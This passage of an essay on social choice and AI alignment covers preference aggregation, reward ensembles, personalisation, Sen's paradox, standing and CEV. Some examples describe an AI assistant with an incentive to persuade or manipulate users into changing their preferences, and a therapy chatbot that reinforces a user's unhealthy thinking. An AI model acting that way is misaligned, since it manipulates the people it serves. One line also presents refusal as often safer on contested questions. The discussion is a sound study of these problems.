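One objection to freezing people's preferences at a fixed date is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them when the system learned his preferences. Freezing preferences also may not prevent influence. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. A fixed date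 would also give political campaigns a reason to influence people just before it.

A second remedy is to extrapolate from people as they were before the system acted. The system could estimate how their preferences would have developed without it, or, as in CEV, what they would want if they knew more. This allows preferences to change while trying to exclude the system's influence. But nobody can observe how people would have lived without the system, so the estimate depends on a model that is hard to check. If the system supplies that model, it influences the result in a new way.

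The world without the system is not a neutral standard either, since advertising and propaganda would still affect people. Using people's natural development as the standard would also give a tutor no credit for improving on it. CEV requires someone to decide which idealised version of a person is the right one. Carroll and colleagues add that serving even a well-chosen set of preferences can lead a system to change people's actual preferences, as with the poet.

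The third remedy is to penalise influence. A single penalty of 100 for persuading the ten people would remove the incentive over three periods, when persuasion gains 74, but not over four, when it gains 122. A penalty of at least 48 for every later period in which people's preferences remain changed would remove the incentive for any number of periods. However, a system that could not distinguish persuasion from teaching would then be penalised for telling someone a fact that changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues also consider banning influence by requiring preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing.

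One proposed compromise lets a system influence people's preferences if every set of preferences they could come to have rates the result at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. This test can still rule out everything except inaction, for instance when one set of preferences strongly favors a conspiracy theory video and another strongly opposes it.

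In other cases the test is too weak. Suppose having no assistant would be worth 0 to the ten people. Quick answers in both periods score 72 by their original preferences and 200 by the preferences they would have after persuasion, so this plan passes. No other plan scores higher by the second set of preferences. The assistant could therefore give quick answers from the start, without persuading anybody, even though eight of the ten people want thorough ones.

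## What is put to a vote, who votes and who chooses the rule

The eight people who want thorough answers and the two who want quick ones are in conflict only because the assistant gives all ten the same kind of answer. If it gave each person the kind they wanted, total satisfaction would rise from 52 to 68. Unlike an election, an assistant can often give different people different results, so its developers may not need a vote.

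### Different answers for different people

Pluralistic alignment methods represent several points of view instead of one. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe developers who sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group, and others who estimate a separate reward for every user. Grouping is crude because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

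Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs neither groups nor a record of who made which pick. They train a small set of reward functions, called an ensemble, and give each one a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer x to y equals the share of people who do. Its error is the average over pairs of

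(weight preferring x to y − share of people preferring x to y)².

In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. An ensemble of two reward functions, one for each ranking, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, matches every vote share exactly. A single ranking has to predict 0% or 100% for each pair, so even the best one has a mean squared error of about 0.11. An ensemble of three reward functions, weighted 4/12, 3/12 and 5/12, can also reproduce the twelve-person cycle. Each function ranks the options consistently, and the cycle appears only in the weighted totals.

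Ensembles can be small. If developers copied the preferences of 25 people drawn at random, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01 for a population of any size. That corresponds to missing the true share of people with a given preference by about ten percentage points. But there would be a 78% chance that the 25 included nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can drop reward functions that conflict with most people's preferences without making the ensemble match the population too much worse. This could remove a small group with unusual views along with the cranks, and developers can't tell the two apart from the data alone.

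To build an ensemble, they fit one reward model to the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, adjust all the weights, and repeat. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human judgments. Two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six. But a single ranking is a weak benchmark, since the Bradley–Terry model fitted to the five people earlier has an error of only 0.03. An ensemble does add separate, coherent viewpoints, each of which can be used to train its own system.

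Developers could show people a range of those systems' answers or merge the answers into one statement. They could also let each user's stated preference select a system, which would give all five people their favourite. Or they could draw a system at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. If the five people asked equally often, this would give the person asking their favourite only 52% of the time, but it would keep the answers varied across the population, which may matter more for stories and pictures than for advice.

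An ensemble can match how a population splits on every pair of options without matching its full rankings. If half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. B is the first choice of half the second population but of nobody in the first, yet an ensemble fitted to the first population's pairwise splits could equally represent the second. A user in the first population might then find that no available system ranks A first.

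### When one person's answer affects another

Giving each person a separate answer works best when each bears the consequences of their own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Faster driving saves the passengers time, but everyone else bears the pollution and climate warming. He cites a finding that a car's energy use per mile varies by 13% depending on how engineers program it. Across all the world's cars, this would be a very large amount of energy, and personalising each car perfectly to its passengers would not take it into account.

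Some systems can't give each person a separate answer. A network of traffic lights can't show green in every direction, however much information it has about each driver. A single very powerful AI system would face such conflicts everywhere. Growing wealth might let everybody live as they liked, but a comment on Arbital's page about CEV points out that many people also have preferences about the world beyond their own lives. If one person wants a valley left wild and another wants a city there, they can't both get what they want.

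Even private conversations with a chatbot have wider effects. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because tailoring answers to each individual could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. They also accept that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the user's views.

Letting individuals decide private matters and voting on the rest can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule without cycles can meet Arrow's unrestricted domain and weak Pareto conditions and also give at least two people a private matter each. A private matter is a pair of outcomes that the rule ranks as that person does, whatever anyone else wants. In the earlier example, respecting each man's private choice means that the lewd man reads the book, although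 both would rather the prude did.

Personalised assistants can produce the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose an assistant that reports the news from their own side or one that is even-handed. Each would like a partisan assistant for themselves, but cares more that the other has an even-handed one:

| | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Ann's is partisan | Only Ben's is partisan |
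| 2 | Neither is partisan | Neither is partisan |
| 3 | Both are partisan | Both are partisan |
| 4 | Only Ben's is partisan | Only Ann's is partisan |

Ann and Ben each prefer to have a partisan assistant, whatever the other chooses. Both therefore end up with one, although both would rather that neither did. Allan Gibbard devised an example with the same structure, in which two neighbours who hate each other choose colours for their houses.

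The paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private choices. Ignoring such preferences is reasonable for house colours, but what Ben hears can affect Ann if he votes. Gibbard's solution was to let people trade their rights away by contract. Ann and Ben could agree to both use even-handed assistants, but millions of users can't negotiate with one another. A developer could instead offer only even-handed assistants. This would be better for everyone if all users are like Ann and Ben, but it would take away a choice that each of them would have used.

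*Republican* accounts of freedom hold that a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's version is formally very close to Sen's condition and is therefore open to the same paradox. Republican freedom also sets a higher standard for personalisation, because a developer who can withdraw a user's settings at any time has power over that user even if the developer never does so.

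### Who counts

When some decisions have to be collective, somebody must decide whose views count, which Baum calls the question of standing. Designers must also settle measurement (how to find out each individual's views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the system, because any process for making them would already need voters, ballots and a rule. For example, American women first got the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

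This undermines one argument for social choice, that designers who feel unqualified to choose an AI system's values can leave the job to society. Society has no single view for them to adopt. For example, if an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, so the designer has to decide which represents her. Studies of how much less people value future benefits than present ones have produced annual discount rates from −6% to infinity, partly because they measured the rates in different ways.

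The hardest cases of standing are those who can't speak for themselves:

| Group | Why leaving them out matters | Why including them is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About a quarter of humanity was under 15 when Baum wrote | Young children can't judge most of the questions |
| Future people | They may vastly outnumber the living | Nobody can ask them, so others must vote for them |
| Animals | Farm robots that learn only from people could continue or worsen cruelty | Designers would have to guess what a cow or a frog wants |
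| AI systems | They might deserve standing as much as people do | They can multiply by copying themselves |

Children are the easiest case, because their parents usually look after their interests and most children will eventually be able to speak for themselves. Future people have no such protection. If they had equal votes and there were 100 of them for each living person, the living would have less than 1% of the votes, and whoever appointed proxies for future people would control the rest. Who exists in the future also depends on the decision. Baum points out that if people would rather stay as they are than become technologically enhanced "posthumans", the existence of posthumans could depend on whether designers give them a say beforehand.

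CEV would count every living person and nobody else. Arbital defends this choice partly as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. CEV would include small children and people who have never heard of AI, because they will live in the resulting future and ignoring them would be unfair. It would leave out animals, the dead and people not yet born, but the AI would include any of these groups if the living would decide on reflection to do so.

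The argument against giving animals a vote is that designers could be mistaken about their moral importance, that their extrapolated wishes might be bizarre, and that people disagree about whether animals matter. On this view, people who care about animals should use some of their own influence to protect them. Suppose ten people would each gain 8 units of utility from a ban on a cruel farming method, and 90 would each lose 0.5 through higher prices. The ban would win by 80 to 45. If each of the 90 lost 1 instead, it would fail by 80 to 90, even if the animals suffered just as much. The animals' suffering affects the outcome only through how much people care about it.

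Arbital's page concedes that the first two arguments would equally justify consulting only the people who built the AI. The case therefore rests mostly on the third, which is partly political. Animals and the dead can't withdraw their support or start a fight over who controls the AI. That may be a good reason to leave them out of an agreement meant to avoid conflict, but it doesn't show that they have no claim to be included. The political argument doesn't clearly favour equal votes for the living either. The same commenter on Arbital's page replied that weighting people by their present influence, or counting everyone who has ever lived, is as natural as giving each living person one vote. If the aim is to avoid conflict, powerful people need enough influence to keep them from resisting, and equal votes would take away most of the influence they have now.

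Arbital's page also considers what should happen if 90% of people, even after reflection, wanted to create artificial people and keep them as slaves. It proposes a series of checks:

1. Work out what everyone would want on reflection.
2. Work out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and let them accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, repeat the first step without the extrapolated views that, given unchecked power, would disregard everyone else.
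4. Let the contributors accept or reject the new result. If they reject it too, shut the system down.

This protects artificial people, but only if the contributors object to slavery. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that an AI's programmers don't inherently deserve a bigger vote than other people.

Baum concludes that designers should worry less about whether to use social choice and more about who counts, because an AI that maximised welfare instead would also need an answer to that question. He is right that a vote can't relieve designers of responsibility. But even after designers decide who votes, the voters still have much to decide, and Baum accepts that social choice may reduce how far designers impose their own views. His example of women's suffrage can also be used to defend voting, since an electorate that unfairly excluded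 women did eventually include them. That took a long time, though, and a system that acts quickly and irreversibly might not leave enough time for such a correction.

### Choosing the rule by a vote

If designers shouldn't pick the aggregation rule themselves, the voters might. In the five-person example, Condorcet methods elect A and the Borda count elects B. Suppose the five first vote on which rule to use, and a third possibility is to let the developer decide, who everyone knows would choose C. People who care only about the result will rank the rules by what each would produce:

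| People | Ranking of the rules |
|---|---|
| 3 | Condorcet method, Borda count, developer |
| 2 | Borda count, developer, Condorcet method |

This is the original profile with new labels. If the five count these ballots by a Condorcet method, the Condorcet method wins, and if they use the Borda count, the Borda count wins by 7 points to 6. Another vote on how to count these ballots would produce the same table, and so would every vote after it. Whoever took the developer off the list would end the regress but would also decide the outcome, because with two options both rules reduce to a majority vote, which the Condorcet method wins by 3 to 2.

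One proposal for value alignment uses approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. Unlike rankings, these ballots show which options each person finds acceptable. Suppose three people approve only the Condorcet method and two approve only the Borda count. The Condorcet method then wins by 3 to 2. If the three also approve the Borda count, it wins by 5 to 3. Approval voting can therefore reveal a rule that everyone finds acceptable, but the three have a reason to hide that they accept the Borda count, since approving it makes the rule they prefer lose.

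The same proposal draws on a four-stage sequence associated with John Rawls and Kenneth Arrow. In Rawls's version, people first choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. They then write a constitution, pass laws and apply the laws to particular cases, learning more about their circumstances at each stage. For an AI system, people could first agree on principles, then on who votes and how votes are combined, then on general policies, and finally on individual answers.

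Choosing the rule early makes agreement easier because people don't yet know which rule will favour them. Suppose each of the five maximises expected utility and must choose between A and B before learning whether they will be one of the three who prefer A or one of the two who prefer B. Everyone values their favourite at 1, and the two value A at 0. If the three value B at 0.9, A has an expected utility of 0.6 and B of 0.94, so all five would want a rule that elects B. If the three value B at only 0.1, its expected utility falls to 0.46, and all five would want a rule that elects A. The choice of rule then depends on how strongly majorities and minorities usually feel, which people can investigate together.

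However, this works only if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Someone who follows Rawls and judges each option by the worst position they might end up in would choose B in both cases, because A always leaves somebody with nothing. The disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls about how to choose behind the veil would therefore lead to a disagreement about which voting rule to adopt.

CEV relies on a similar idea. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both might accept an AI that works out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about values might agree on a procedure for extrapolating them, especially before anyone knows what it will recommend.

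The analogy with scientists measuring the electron's mass has two weaknesses. The electron has one mass, so the scientists have good reason to trust the same method, but Arbital's page expresses doubt that everyone's moral questions have the same answers. People can also guess the results of a procedure in advance. A member of a small religious group may expect to be outvoted under any procedure that counts everyone, and so have little reason to agree to one.

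An agreement made in ignorance may also break down once people see the result. In another of the page's examples, ancient Greeks who value glorious deaths in battle build a CEV system, look at its plan for the future and are horrified to find no battles in it. If they can change the plan, the procedure no longer binds them, but without looking at it they couldn't catch a programming error that would destroy them. One suggested compromise is to let a single person inspect the result and say only "proceed" or "stop". This limits the temptation to tinker, but the whole future then depends on one person's decision.

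### Whether the result has a vote's authority

People who lose an election often accept the result because they had an equal say, knew what they were voting on and will get another chance. Averaging people's preferences provides none of these conditions. The annotators in RLHF are usually paid workers, and the system's users didn't choose them as representatives. A representative sample, such as the one that voted on a chatbot's constitution, is better evidence of what the public wants, but the rest of the public hasn't authorised the sample to decide for them.

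Baum distinguishes two arguments for social choice that are easy to confuse. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The other is that crowds choose better than individuals, as Condorcet's jury theorem suggests for questions of fact. The second argument needs a standard for better choices that is independent of the crowd. Otherwise it claims only that the crowd does well by the crowd's own standard. It also gives people who simply want something different no reason to defer to the crowd.

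The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task of alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which doesn't require first discovering the true moral theory. He considers several ways to do this, including voting, looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights, and asking what people would choose without knowing their own position in society. On this view, an aggregate of people's values has authority only if the procedure behind it is fair, and a developer can't establish fairness by showing that a reward model accurately predicts people's choices.

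Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target. They argue that a preference shows which option someone picks but not the values and reasons behind the pick, that some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients prefer a medical assistant that doesn't mention side effects. Any majority rule would choose that assistant, but a standard for medical advisers could require it to mention dangerous side effects.

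The best defence of aggregation is that negotiation has to end somehow. Patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about what a good medical adviser does, as well as about individual answers. If a change needs everyone's consent, anybody can block it and the existing standard stays in force. Otherwise, the negotiators need a rule for deciding when enough people agree, so they must again choose among majority votes, weighted sums and bargains. Aggregation can also start from standards instead of raw preferences, and people can vote to protect some standards as rights that later votes may not override, although Sen's theorem means that this will sometimes leave everyone with an outcome they like less than an available alternative.

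An explicit voting rule is also easier to challenge than a developer's statement that its system follows the norms of a good assistant. If the developer publishes the ballots and the rule, a losing group can recount the votes, show that another rule would have favoured it, and argue for a change. But publication helps only if voters understand what they are deciding. Condorcet's political writings suggest that elections need institutions that make as many voters as possible honest, well informed, independent-minded and concerned for others. Comparing two answers for a few seconds does little to encourage any of these qualities.

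A result also needs more authority if people can't reverse it. A chatbot's developer can hold a new vote every year and retrain the system, so a bad rule does limited damage. But people who live under a single system powerful enough to enforce the first result may never get to vote again.
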